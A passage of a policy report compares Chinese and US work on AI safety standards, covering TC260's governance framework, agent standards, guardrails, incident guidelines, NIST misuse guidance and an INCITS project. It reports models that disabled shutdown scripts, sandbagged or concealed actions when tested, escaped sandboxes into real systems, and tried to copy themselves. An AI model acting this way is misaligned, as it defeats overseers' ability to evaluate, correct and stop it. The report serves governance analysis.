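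Other Chinese researchers have sought a more exact method. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究*, find that existing schemes for grading language model risks are fragmented, with a gap between theory and practice. They adapt DREAD, a software security method that scores threats on factors such as likely damage and ease of exploitation, to sort risks into high, medium and low. Assessors who disagree can at least compare their scores to see where their judgements differ.

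### Agents, deception and resistance to shutdown

In version 1.0, TC260 placed loss of control under "ethical risks", beside social discrimination, and described it as something that might happen in the future. In version 3.0, TC260 also lists a related problem, behaviour that deviates from expectations, among the risks of models themselves. To complete a task, a model may take system permissions or outside resources without authorisation and get around safeguards. It may also deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse users' instructions.

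A text box gives examples from industry reports, without naming any models. Some models that were told to shut down edited or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. Others detected that they were being tested, then deliberately performed worse or concealed their actions to get a more favourable result. Some also broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores.

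The last example resembles the July 2026 intrusion at the model repository Hugging Face, which The Straits Times attributes to escaped OpenAI agents. The newspaper also reports that in August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, got past a sandbox (an isolated test environment) of the British AI Security Institute.

These descriptions are much easier to turn into tests than a fear that AI will seek power. A laboratory could instruct a model to shut down partway through each of a thousand tasks and count how often it shuts down. A committee would have to choose the tasks and decide what failure rate, if any, is acceptable.

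Deception is harder to handle because it can make test results misleading. A model that recognises the shutdown test might obey during it and resist in ordinary use. TC260 acknowledges that such behaviour challenges the validity of safety evaluations and people's ability to control and interrupt a model. A standard for test methods would therefore need a way to show that the results still hold when the model has no sign that it is being tested.

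Version 3.0 also has a separate category for agents. TC260 groups their risks under identity and permissions, reasoning and planning, tool use, and memory. For example, an agent might act on false information an attacker has planted in its memory. An appendix sets out how organisations should manage agents, an approach OhmyNews compares to managing staff from hiring to departure. Each agent gets its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person approves high-risk operations. When an organisation retires an agent, it withdraws the agent's credentials and clears any processes still running.

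An auditor could check most of this from access records, so these are some of the most usable countermeasures in the three editions. They work best while an agent stays within the systems its operator manages. They would do less to stop an agent that had stolen credentials for somebody else's network, a scenario close to TC260's examples.

TC260 now distinguishes cyberattacks by people using AI from those an AI starts without being told to. In the first case, an attacker can launch a complex attack by giving commands in ordinary language. In the second, an agent with a legitimate task breaks the rules and starts an attack. A committee would need different requirements for the two, because training a model to refuse criminals' requests would not prevent an attack that nobody requested, and limiting an agent's permissions would not stop a criminal who runs the agent himself.

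TC260 is also now more specific about open models. It says users can remove, weaken or bypass a model's safeguards, and the developer cannot repair every copy at once. It criticises closed models too, because their developers design the safeguards alone and outsiders struggle to audit them. Testing before release therefore matters more for open models, while a standard for closed models could require developers to give auditors access and make repairs promptly.

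Better descriptions of the risks have not yet led to tests for them. In the state broadcaster CNR's report *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei of the internet regulator's data and technology centre says that regular professional testing of safety guardrails is still missing and urgently needed, as are tests for contaminated training data and for backdoors in open-source components. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks. All three would still need agreed methods.

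### Growing concern or a minor item

Some Chinese experts see a change in official thinking. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology whom Sheehan and Singer quote, considers the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important updates in version 2.0, which also added a governance principle on preventing loss of control. China Daily (2025) reports that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called the shift towards keeping AI under human control a "major leap" in the logic of governance.

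Signs of this also appear outside the risk list. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) points to the framework's call for consensus-based guidelines on catastrophic risks. TC260 added that call after version 1.0 and repeats it in version 3.0. In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 also warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, perhaps beyond what people can predict or control. President Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should always remain under human control.

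There is also a good case that frontier risks remain a minor item. Sheehan and Singer count nearly thirty risks in version 2.0. They note that control over politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, and they don't expect that to change. A week after that version appeared, TC260 published guidelines on responding to AI emergencies that did not explicitly address frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. The newsletter also reported that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority. Brian Tse, Concordia AI's founder, says in CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in how they frame and prioritise them.

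It is also unclear whether TC260 writes the framework mainly for foreign readers. It presented version 1.0 as a way to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative, and the first two versions came with official English translations. Version 3.0 appeared shortly before a meeting between Presidents Xi and Trump, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* discussed the release and the meeting together in a brief of 23 September 2026. If the framework were mainly diplomacy, its wording would be weaker evidence of what Chinese regulators intend to require at home.

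Sheehan and Singer conclude that version 2.0 was mainly for a domestic audience. TC260 released it at a Chinese cybersecurity event, not at the United Nations General Assembly a week later, and the first version had already led to domestic standards. This domestic focus makes the growing attention to frontier risks more credible, but doesn't show how highly TC260 ranks them. Its choice of which standards to write is better evidence, because each one takes experts and time. TC260's priorities for 2026, as AI Safety in China lists them, include agent safety and guardrails but have no separate entry for weapons or cyber misuse. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that China has also begun drafting a mandatory standard on agent safety.

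## China's plans for AI safety standards

Chinese committees have planned standards for several of the frontier risks in TC260's framework, but most of these standards still exist only as titles. The main exception is a mandatory standard on AI agents, which the Standardization Administration of China approved as a project in July 2026.

### Three committees with overlapping work

TC260 writes standards on cybersecurity, data security and AI safety. Its chairman, Wang Jingtao, is a deputy director of the Cyberspace Administration of China, so the internet regulator directly influences the technical details behind its own rules. TC260 publishes national standards, implementation guidelines, and technical documents that it may later turn into national standards.

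The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has had its own AI standards committee since December 2024, with a working group on safety and governance. This committee mainly writes industry standards, which rank below national ones.

SAC/TC28/SC42, or SAC/SC42 for short, is the Chinese counterpart of the international AI subcommittee, SC 42. SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) lists the Chinese subcommittee's scope as basics such as terminology, technology, products, risk management and trustworthiness. SAC/SC42 has over 100 experts registered with the international subcommittee.

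The division of labour isn't strict. The China Electronics Standardization Institute provides the secretariat for both TC260 and SAC/SC42. All three committees are working on AI agents. TC260 is writing security requirements, SAC/SC42 has written documents on how agents from different companies identify and communicate with each other, and the industry ministry has proposed standards on agent interfaces.

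### TC260's map of standards

TC260 published its draft AI Safety Standards System on 26 January 2025 to help carry out version 1.0 of its governance framework. An annex matches standards to the framework's risks. SESEC (2025) counted 16 documents TC260 had already published: 12 recommended national standards, one technical document and three implementation guidelines. Another eight were in progress, including one mandatory standard. These add up to 24, the same total Concordia AI gives for "current and future standards", so that total probably excludes entries TC260 only intended to write.

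Most entries related to frontier risk were intentions of this kind. The table compares their status in January 2025 with later work on the same subjects.

| Subject | January 2025 | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse in cyberattacks | Some standards approved, others in progress | One related example in a September 2025 guideline |
| Agent safety | Planned | Mandatory standard approved as a project in July 2026 |
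| Risk assessment | Planned | Draft on grading AI applications released in July 2026 |
| Testing benchmarks | Planned | State-led benchmark under construction in July 2026 |
| Multimodal safety | Planned | SAC/SC42 project on models that handle several kinds of data |
| Safety alignment | Planned | No matching title on TC260's spring 2026 agenda |
| Guardrails against loss of control | Planned | No matching title on that agenda |

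Cyberattack misuse looks like the most advanced subject, but a standard's place on the map shows little about what the standard requires. As with the countermeasure in version 1.0 of the framework, a standard on protecting models against tampering could count as covering this risk even if it did not require testing whether a model helps attackers.

The later work on benchmarks also focuses on issues other than frontier risk. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the state-led benchmark addresses concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

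TC260 may still change its entire plan for AI safety standards. According to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 closes consultation on draft “Artificial Intelligence Safety Standard System (V1.0)”* (2025), the committee stopped taking comments on the draft on 21 February 2025 and began processing them. More than a year later, its new working group on AI safety discussed a framework for AI security standards at its first meeting.

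### The guardrails guide

In the 2025 draft, TC260 proposed an "AI Safety Guardrails Construction Guide" to address loss of control. Guardrails are controls that keep a model's behaviour within limits. For example, one might block an agent's attempt to copy files to an unknown server and alert an operator.

Concordia AI could not confirm that anyone was writing the guide in 2025. SESEC's *Agenda of SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026), which lists the AI safety projects that TC260 discussed in spring 2026, does not mention it. The list includes only six of the eight new proposals, however, so the guide could be one of the other two. TC260 named guardrails among its priorities for 2026, but in September an official at the internet regulator said that regular testing of guardrails was still missing. The guide therefore still seems to be only a title in a plan, the second of the six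 stages of coverage, as it was in January 2025.

One obstacle may be the term "loss of control" itself. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), a study from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, finds no definition of the term in the Chinese literature on AI. The study distinguishes two senses. A system can fail to operate according to set rules or people's wishes, or people can lose the ability to operate and manage it.

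The two senses would set different requirements for developers following the guide, and an agent could meet one but not the other. Under the first, a developer would need to list what an agent must not do and show that the guardrails prevent it. Under the second, the developer would need to show that its staff can stop the agent, whatever the agent is doing.

A lack of expertise seems a less likely explanation for the delay. Zhou Bowen, who chairs TC260's working group on AI safety, directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In 2025 researchers there published a method for measuring whether agents copy themselves without permission, which AI Safety in China summarises. They tested how models responded when a system's workload suddenly rose or when the model's own operating resources were cut, since either might prompt copying. They checked whether the model judged that it should act, formed an intention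 to copy itself, succeeded, and verified that the copy had achieved its purpose. Over half of the 21 models showed a tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication.

A committee could adapt this method for the guide by having developers run the same situations with guardrails on and report how far each model got. The committee would still have to decide which failures matter. A model that forms an intention to copy itself but cannot may be harmless today, though a more capable successor might succeed.

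The guide could become part of a larger programme. On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, promised safety standards and ethical guidelines for the whole life cycle of AI. Báo Mới's Vietnamese report on his remarks, *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*, presents the plan as a way to prevent loss of control but mentions no specific standard or deadline.

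### The new working group and its projects

TC260 announced its AI safety working group, WG9, on 20 March 2026, according to Trivium China's *China establishes dedicated working group for AI safety standards* (2026). WG9 surveys existing AI safety standards, proposes a framework for new ones and writes them. SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) reports that WG9 has 89 member organisations, including the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Siemens.

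Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that WG9 discussed 16 proposed national standards at a meeting on 12 and 13 May, with over 350 people attending. These standards probably included projects from the agenda of six weeks earlier, which covered government use of large models, human-like chatbots, agents, code generation, training data, the detection of AI-generated content, the protection of minors, the maturity of security practices, and the grading of applications.

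Of these, only the work on agents has a clear link to frontier risk. Two other projects might have one, depending on their text. A standard on code-generation services could require providers to refuse requests for malware, or it could deal only with security flaws in ordinary code. A guide to building a secure training corpus could fill a gap in TC260's framework by specifying which weapons data to remove, though none of the titles on the agenda mentions weapons.

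The mandatory agent standard covers applications that use tools to carry out tasks for a user, whether they run on a phone, on a computer or in the cloud. According to SESEC, it includes provisions on identity, permissions, logs, human intervention in high-risk operations, blocking of abnormal behaviour and emergency shutdown. The last three are directly relevant to loss of control because people can use them to correct or stop an agent.

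Some participants objected that the technology is immature, that early binding rules could hold back innovation, and that nobody has clearly defined an "intelligent agent". The lack of a clear definition is a particularly serious problem for a mandatory standard, because companies are not allowed to sell products that fail to meet it. For example, a shop's chatbot that looks up orders is using a tool to meet a customer's need. If that makes it an agent, the shop may need an emergency shutdown procedure for a system that can do very little harm.

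The Standardization Administration approved the project anyway, as number 20263116-Q-252. The People's Posts and Telecommunications News, a telecoms newspaper, reports that the state-owned operator China Mobile leads the drafting, with the China Electronics Standardization Institute and the national computer emergency response centre. The project's stated aim is to turn broad safety limits into testable requirements.

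However, the standard focuses on agent products and services offered to the public. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reports that Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, warned on 1 September of frontier models that bypass sandboxes and attack real systems outside. A model that escapes from a developer's laboratory before release isn't a public product, so the standard may not apply to it. In that case, the standard would not require the developer to fit an emergency shutdown before release, when the developer knows least about what the model can do.

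The standard could instead set measurable requirements for implementing a policy that three Chinese authorities issued in May 2026. The policy names "operational loss of control" as a risk of agents and requires developers to become better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. For example, the standard could set a maximum time for an agent to stop after an operator's command.

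The standard may not appear for some time. WG9's leaders expect approval of a companion standard on human-like chatbots in April 2027, a year after the regulation it supports. TC260's data security group has also proposed a standard on how agents process data, which would require two people to verify some high-risk operations in areas such as critical infrastructure.

SAC/SC42's work on agents is further along but has less to do with frontier risk. In June 2026 the government published seven guidance documents on connecting agents, numbered GB/Z 185-2026. They cover identity codes for agents, and officials had issued more than 2,000 codes by July, according to the Hong Kong news agency ET Net. The market regulator plans to make the identity code standards mandatory eventually. The codes would help investigators trace a registered agent to its operator, but probably not an agent running on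 stolen credentials.

### The draft standard on grading applications

On 15 July 2026, TC260 released a draft standard that sets out a method for applying the framework's grading principles. According to China Briefing, developers and operators first classify an application by where people use it, what task it performs and how capable and autonomous it is. They then estimate the probability and severity of each risk and assign one of five levels, from "low" to "extraordinarily major". The overall grade is the strictest applicable level.

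TC260's rule about the strictest level matters for rare but catastrophic risks. Suppose an AI assistant for chemists has a low risk of leaking data but a small chance of helping someone make a nerve agent. Averaging the two risks might give a moderate grade. Under TC260's rule, the weapons risk alone could put the assistant in a high grade, if the company looks for this risk and estimates it honestly.

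An appendix to the draft lists risks in five domains: cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition and ethics. Frontier risks have no separate domain, so weapons misuse and loss of control would have to fit into one of these. A high grade has few consequences by itself, but China Briefing suggests that regulators could later attach stricter filing, assessment or licensing requirements to the higher grades.

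WG9 is also preparing guidance for particular sectors. On 18 July, its members voted on whether to seek public comment on six documents covering broadcasting, education, finance, health, emergency management and government services, according to the news digest *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (每日新闻摘录, 2026). Like the grading draft, these documents cover applications rather than newly trained models.

### The industry ministry's guide

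The industry ministry's committee published its own draft guide on 27 March 2025. The guide lists planned standards on governance, infrastructure, cybersecurity, data, algorithms and models, applications, and the use of AI for security. Concordia AI identifies four planned subjects related to frontier safety: interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its outputs), risk classification, the safety of agent applications, and risk governance.

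These links are less direct than the one between TC260's guardrails guide and loss of control. Interpretability could help a developer discover that a model is deceiving its evaluators, but a bank could also use it to explain why its credit model rejected an applicant. A standard's title alone doesn't show which use it will serve.

The committee planned to finish the standards in two to three years, between March 2027 and March 2028. It has not finished them, but the target period has not passed. In the autumn of 2026 the ministry was still proposing new projects. DoNews' *AI智能体标准立项，安全治理从模型走向接口协议* (2026) reports that one batch of proposed industry standards included AI safety governance, agent interfaces, and security for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to outside tools and data. Even if these projects were approved quickly, there would be little time to write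 the standards before March 2027.

### Did China meet its 2024 targets?

The industry ministry, the internet regulator, the economic planning agency and the Standardization Administration issued national guidelines in June 2024. The guidelines set three numerical goals for 2026: over 50 new national and industry standards, more than 1,000 companies promoting and applying standards, and participation in at least 20 international standards. CSET's English translation is titled *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2025).

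China has almost certainly met the international goal. In November 2026, the State Administration for Market Regulation said China had led the development of 78 international AI standards (Xinhua, *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI*, 2026). Leading is more than the guidelines asked for. However, 49 of the 78 concern particular sectors, such as smart cities and manufacturing, and the total isn't limited to work since 2024. SAC/SC42's count for the international AI subcommittee alone was much smaller. As of December 2025, SAC/SC42 experts had led six published standards and were leading five more.

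One of those six, ISO/IEC TS 8200, covers the controllability of automated AI systems, so Chinese experts have already led international work on a subject close to loss of control. Another Chinese-led project gives guidance on the risks of generative AI, but the market regulator describes it as a response to deepfakes and model "poisoning" (corrupting a model's training).

The goal of 50 domestic standards is harder to assess. By December 2025, SAC/SC42 and a national coordinating group had identified 344 standards for China's AI system, 136 of them national and 208 for particular sectors, but this total includes planned standards and doesn't show how many were finished. *TC260 National AI Standards* (2026), a guide by the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions, puts the number published at 83. The consultancy may have mistaken planned standards for published ones, since SESEC reported in July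 2025 that the planning system as a whole had 83 national standards.

China is still likely to meet the goal because it is publishing standards quickly. ZDNet Korea's *말로만 끝내지 않는 中…AI 안전 논문 폭증에 연구그룹 '3배' 늘었다* (2025), an article on a study by Concordia AI, reports that China issued as many national AI standards in the first half of 2025 as in the previous three years combined. Industry standards also count towards the goal.

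China could meet the guidelines' target of 50 standards without addressing frontier risks, for example by publishing only standards on chips, speech recognition and factory equipment. Safety and governance is one of the guidelines' seven parts. Its subjects include data security, content labels, robustness, fairness and ethical review, but it doesn't mention weapons or loss of control.

Even standards for testing models can omit these risks. In December 2025 China published three recommended standards on large models, which the China Electronics Standardization Institute considers the country's first national framework for evaluating them. The standards cover general requirements, test methods, and the maturity of a provider's services. SESEC says the committee developed them to support existing rules on synthetic content and generative AI services, so they may also focus on content.

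### From long-term risks to a service standard

TC260 named several frontier risks before it published its governance framework. In February 2024, it issued a technical document on the safety of generative AI services. Ng says in *AI Policy in China*, a talk based on Concordia AI's research, that TC260 suggested providers pay close attention to long-term risks. These included deception, self-replication, self-modification, and misuse in cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons.

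The TC260 document contained no concrete tests for frontier AI risks, but it mattered because developers had to assess the safety of generative AI services before registering them with the government, and these assessments largely followed the document. If it had required a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons, every developer seeking registration would have had a strong reason to run one.

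TC260 then began turning the document into a recommended national standard, which would have more authority. The first draft of the standard, published in May 2024 and translated by CSET as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), did not specify the long-term risks. CSET's summary of the draft mentions copyright infringement and criticism of the Party's monopoly on power.

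Ng left open whether the final standard would include the risks again, since TC260 had just discussed them at length in its governance framework. The final version took effect in 2025. The study that ZDNet Korea describes covers the period up to June 2025 and finds that existing Chinese standards mainly address near-term problems such as content filtering, while frontier risks appear in the roadmaps. This suggests that the final standard did not add serious testing for frontier risks, but the evidence is indirect because the study covers many standards.

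The drafters may have dropped the risks because they considered them less urgent or found them hard to put into a standard. A provider can check a sample of a chatbot's answers for banned content, but there is no obvious criterion for whether it has followed advice to "pay close attention" to self-replication.

The advice doesn't seem to have led to much publicly reported testing either. The same study found that, of 13 leading Chinese AI companies, nine had published technical reports and three had disclosed specific results of safety evaluations. None had published results on CBRN misuse or loss of control. Some may have tested for these risks privately, but a buyer or regulator abroad could not have known.

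### The emergency response guideline

TC260 published a guideline on AI emergencies on 22 September 2025. It covers incidents involving content, data, and cyberattacks such as tampering with a model. Its examples of harmful content include an AI system sharing hacking or data theft techniques. AI Safety in China finds no reference to other dangerous forms of misuse or to loss of control. The guideline is therefore a useful test of whether existing procedures could handle a frontier risk they don't mention.

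The guideline sets four levels of incident severity, based on the importance of the services or data affected, business losses and harm to society. For example, AI misinformation that threatens national security is in the top level, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data is in the second. Companies must prepare response teams and drills, monitor their systems, contain incidents, report significant ones to regulators and review what went wrong.

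Suppose an agent copies itself to a rented server abroad and stays idle. No user has seen harmful content, no data has leaked and no outsider has attacked the model, so the company may not recognise this as an incident under the guideline. If it does, the severity criteria point to a low level, because neither customers nor the public have been harmed yet. The suggested containment measures, such as suspending the service or retraining the model, also depend on the company controlling every running copy.

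Cyber misuse fits better, because if a chatbot gives a criminal working instructions for breaking into a hospital's network, the company could treat this as a content incident, suspend the service and tell the regulator. But its staff would first have to notice one dangerous conversation among millions, and the severity level would depend on what the criminal did afterwards.

*AI Safety in China* argues that companies could later use the same teams and reporting channels for frontier risks. This is plausible, since a company that has practised shutting down a service will probably do it faster in a real emergency. TC260 could extend the guideline fairly easily by adding unauthorised copying and escape from a test environment as incident types, and by grading incidents on how much control the company has lost as well as on the damage so far.

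### How far each risk has come

Newer guidance names more risks but brings them little closer to a standard. In May 2026, TC260's official explanation of its ethics guide listed "Control Remains with Humans" among nine principles, according to SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005* (2026). Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, notes that under version 3.0 of the governance framework, developers are asked to validate safety during training, but independent evaluators have no enforceable right of access.

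The table shows the furthest stage each risk appears to have reached in China, on the scale from 1 (named in a framework) to 6 (used in assessment).

| Frontier risk | Furthest stage | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse in cyberattacks | 5: published | Approved standards on TC260's 2025 map, with no known requirement to test how much a model helps attackers |
| CBRN misuse | 1: named | The 2024 technical document and the governance frameworks |
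| Misuse of open models | 1: named | Versions 2.0 and 3.0 of the governance framework |
| Loss of control over agents offered to the public | 3: approved as a project | The mandatory agent standard, with provisions on human intervention and emergency shutdown |
| Loss of control over AI models more generally | 2: listed as planned | The proposed guardrails guide |
| Self-replication | 1: named | The 2024 technical document and the governance frameworks |
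| Deception of evaluators | 1: named | Version 3.0 of the governance framework |
| AI that speeds up its own improvement | 1: named | Version 3.0 of the governance framework |

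## United States guidance and the frontier AI risk standard

The most direct American attempt at a standard for frontier AI risks comes from a private committee, the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), which opened the project to participants in June 2026. The government's closest counterpart is NIST guidance on misuse, whose latest draft dates from January 2025.

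### Who does what

US federal agencies can publish guidelines on their own authority, but they leave most standards to private bodies. ANSI accredits many of these bodies, including INCITS, and checks that their procedures are open and fair.

NIST supports these bodies without directing them. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a March 2026 presentation, lists three tasks for the agency: research before a standard exists, expert help while a committee writes it, and tools for using it afterwards. For example, NIST staff in SC 42, the international AI subcommittee, edit a common data format for reporting AI incidents. They also contribute to standards on red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers.

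In a pilot called Zero Drafts, NIST writes the first version of a standard itself. It collects comments on an outline and then on a draft, and submits the text to a standards body through the usual process. NIST hopes this will save time and bring in people who would not join a committee. The pilot is producing two documents, one on documenting datasets and models and one on testing.

This division of labour is the main reason the United States has no single state plan like China's. China's Standardization Administration could approve a mandatory standard on AI agents, with a state-owned company leading the drafting. NIST can tell INCITS that a subject is urgent, but INCITS needs members willing to write the standard. The American equivalent of a plan is therefore spread over NIST's list of priorities and the work programmes of many private bodies. A subject on NIST's list may have no one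 working on it, and committees can also choose their own subjects, as INCITS did with frontier risk, which NIST never listed.

### The 2024 plan and what followed

*A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (AI 100-5) is the closest thing to a national plan. NIST published it in July 2024 under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI. It sorts topics into three tiers by how much the world needs a standard, how much international involvement would help, how urgent the work is and how ready the science is.

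The top tier, for topics that are urgent and ready for standardization, covers terminology, measurement methods, the origins of digital content, risk management, security and privacy, transparency between companies in the supply chain, training data, and incident response. The second tier covers energy use, conformity assessment, and test datasets. The third covers interpretability and the design of human-AI interaction, which still need much basic research.

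None of these topics directly addresses catastrophic risk, weapons misuse or loss of control, though some could support work on them. For example, a committee would need good red-teaming methods to test whether a model helps attackers. But NIST thought red-teaming and tests for safety risks might need more research before anyone could standardise them. The plan does mention AI-enabled cybercrime, in a box about the needs of poorer countries.

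NIST was aware of the omitted risks, since the same executive order defined "dual-use foundation models" partly by their potential to help with CBRN weapons, carry out powerful cyberattacks or evade human control. It seems to have considered these subjects too immature for standards. The plan warned that a standard written before the science was mature could be "unhelpful, counterproductive, or even technically incoherent", and NIST addressed misuse in guidance instead.

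President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. NIST had promised to report to the president on the government's progress within 180 days of publishing the plan, and that deadline was about two days away. The plan lost its presidential mandate, but NIST still had it online in 2026, and NIST's March 2026 presentation repeats the plan's three tiers of priorities.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has a different emphasis. It contains over 90 actions, of which NIST leads 31 and supports another 15. Its standards policy is for the State and Commerce departments to use America's position in international bodies to promote approaches to AI governance that favour innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. This gives US delegates a negotiating position but doesn't specify which standards they should write.

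NIST's strategy for 2026 is more technical. It prioritises consistent measurement of AI systems, faster evaluation of their capabilities, and AI agents that raise manufacturing productivity or defend critical infrastructure. In February 2026 CAISI, the NIST centre for AI testing, began an initiative on standards for agents. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*, the initiative promotes industry-led standards and open-source protocols, and supports research on agents' security and identity. Some of this work is relevant to loss of control, because an operator who can identify an agent and limit its permissions has a better chance of stopping it.

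### CAISI's part in standards

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, and the administration has since renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It tests models, develops best practices, and serves as the AI industry's main point of contact in the federal government. It doesn't approve standards, although its name includes the word.

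CAISI's tests could give standards committees evidence that few others have. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*, a May 2026 press release that also covers Microsoft and xAI, reports more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none, so government testers can measure capabilities that a model's usual refusals would hide.

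However, a committee cannot learn from results that stay secret. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, and the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026) reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The centre also had no permanent leader, and its $10 million annual budget was about an eighth of its British counterpart's. A month earlier, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. Some critics fear that politics could shape the centre's findings, while others think closer ties to the White House could bring it more influence and money.

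In October 2026 the centre and two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an agent undermines its operator's controls without instruction. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that they cover training and evaluation, and include confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work. China's planned agent standard may not cover this period. NIST is also considering adding a part on misuse and unintended actions to its general incident response guide, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

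### NIST's draft guidance on misuse

The most detailed American guidance on frontier risk is NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), or AI 800-1. It addresses developers in particular and covers the deliberate use of their models to harm public safety, including through CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. Separate appendices apply the guidance to chemical and biological misuse and to cyber misuse.

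NIST asks developers to consider marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what attackers could already do with other tools. If a search engine finds the same instructions just as easily, the model adds little. The guidance has seven objectives, each with several practices and recommendations. One example from each shows how specific they are:

1. Identify potential misuse risk: before training, the developer draws up "threat profiles". Each one names an attacker, the chain of tasks the attacker must complete, the tasks a model could help with and the resulting harm. For a nerve agent attack, a model might help plan the synthesis but not obtain the chemicals.
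2. Plan to manage the risk: the developer matches each dangerous capability it expects with the safeguards it would need. It can then budget for them before the model exists, instead of looking for a quick fix just before release.
3. Protect the model from unauthorised access: if safety depends on keeping a model secret, the developer should build it only once the risk of theft is low enough. If that risk rises, it should adjust or halt development.
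4. Measure the risk: the developer compares its red team's skills, time and resources with those of a real attacker. If the attacker would have more, it can compensate by making the red team's task easier, for example by dividing it into steps.
5. Mitigate the risk before deployment: the developer leaves a margin of safety between the risk it has estimated and the risk it will accept, because attackers may find new ways to misuse a model after release. The margin should be larger for severe or uncertain harms.
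6. Monitor and respond to misuse: the developer promises not to sue outside researchers or restrict their accounts if they look for flaws in good faith and follow its disclosure policy.
7. Disclose risk management practices: the developer regularly publishes reports on its evaluations and safeguards, leaving out details that would help attackers.

An auditor could check much of this, because NIST also lists the records that would show whether a developer had followed each practice. For red-teaming, these include details of the team's goal, expertise, access to the model and available time. TC260 is often less clear about what evidence would show that a developer had carried out its countermeasures.

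The guidance is weaker on how much risk is too much. Suppose two developers each find that a red team can extract part of a toxin recipe in 3 of every 100 attempts. One releases its model and the other delays. Both could be following the guidance, because NIST lets each organisation judge the risk against its own tolerance. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the research group GovAI's response to the first draft, Schuett, Williams and colleagues asked NIST to cover capability thresholds, which would have narrowed this discretion.

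The guidance also has a gap on loss of control. A model's ability to evade human oversight can qualify it as a dual-use foundation model, but the guidance focuses on people who misuse models and excludes accidental harms. A developer whose agent might copy itself to another server would find useful advice on security and testing, but no objective for keeping the agent under control.

NIST released the first draft in July 2024 and revised it after comments from more than 70 experts in industry, academia and civil society. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research organisations that promotes open AI development, says NIST adopted many of its recommendations. In the second draft, for example, NIST notes that releasing a model's weights is hard to reverse. It suggests that developers consider offering access through their own servers first, but doesn't tell them to keep weights private.

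Comments on the second draft of AI 800-1 closed on 15 March 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* listed no later step as of December 2025, so the document seems to have remained a draft, although NIST has not announced that it abandoned the work.

On 24 November 2026 NIST released another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, and invited comments until 22 February. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term the Trump administration uses for AI, and uplift is the extra ability that a model gives its user. The title suggests that the draft would replace at most the guidance on measurement, the fourth objective, and not the guidance on security, deployment decisions or monitoring.

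### The INCITS project

On 16 June 2026, ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited people from industry, government, academia and civil society to join the INCITS project, "Information Technology—Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI". Unlike NIST's guidance, the resulting framework would be a voluntary consensus standard, so it could count among the "national standards" that California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to address in their frameworks.

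The project covers the most advanced general-purpose AI systems and the whole process of managing their risks. According to ANSI, such systems may endanger the public, for example by helping someone create advanced cyber or biological threats. The announcement doesn't mention chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, but its examples are not a complete list, so the project could also cover them.

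Loss of control isn't named either. Rohit Israni, who chairs the INCITS committee on AI, refers to risks that may emerge from "increasingly autonomous and capable systems." This wording could cover an agent that escapes its operator, or only an agent that a criminal directs. The committee will have to decide which it means, because the two cases call for different safeguards.

The committee will also have to decide what makes a risk "unique" to frontier AI. People can write phishing emails without AI or with older models, so a strict reading might exclude phishing. But a frontier model that runs thousands of tailored attacks at once might create a new risk. The committee could borrow NIST's idea of marginal risk and ask how much risk the model adds instead of whether the crime is new.

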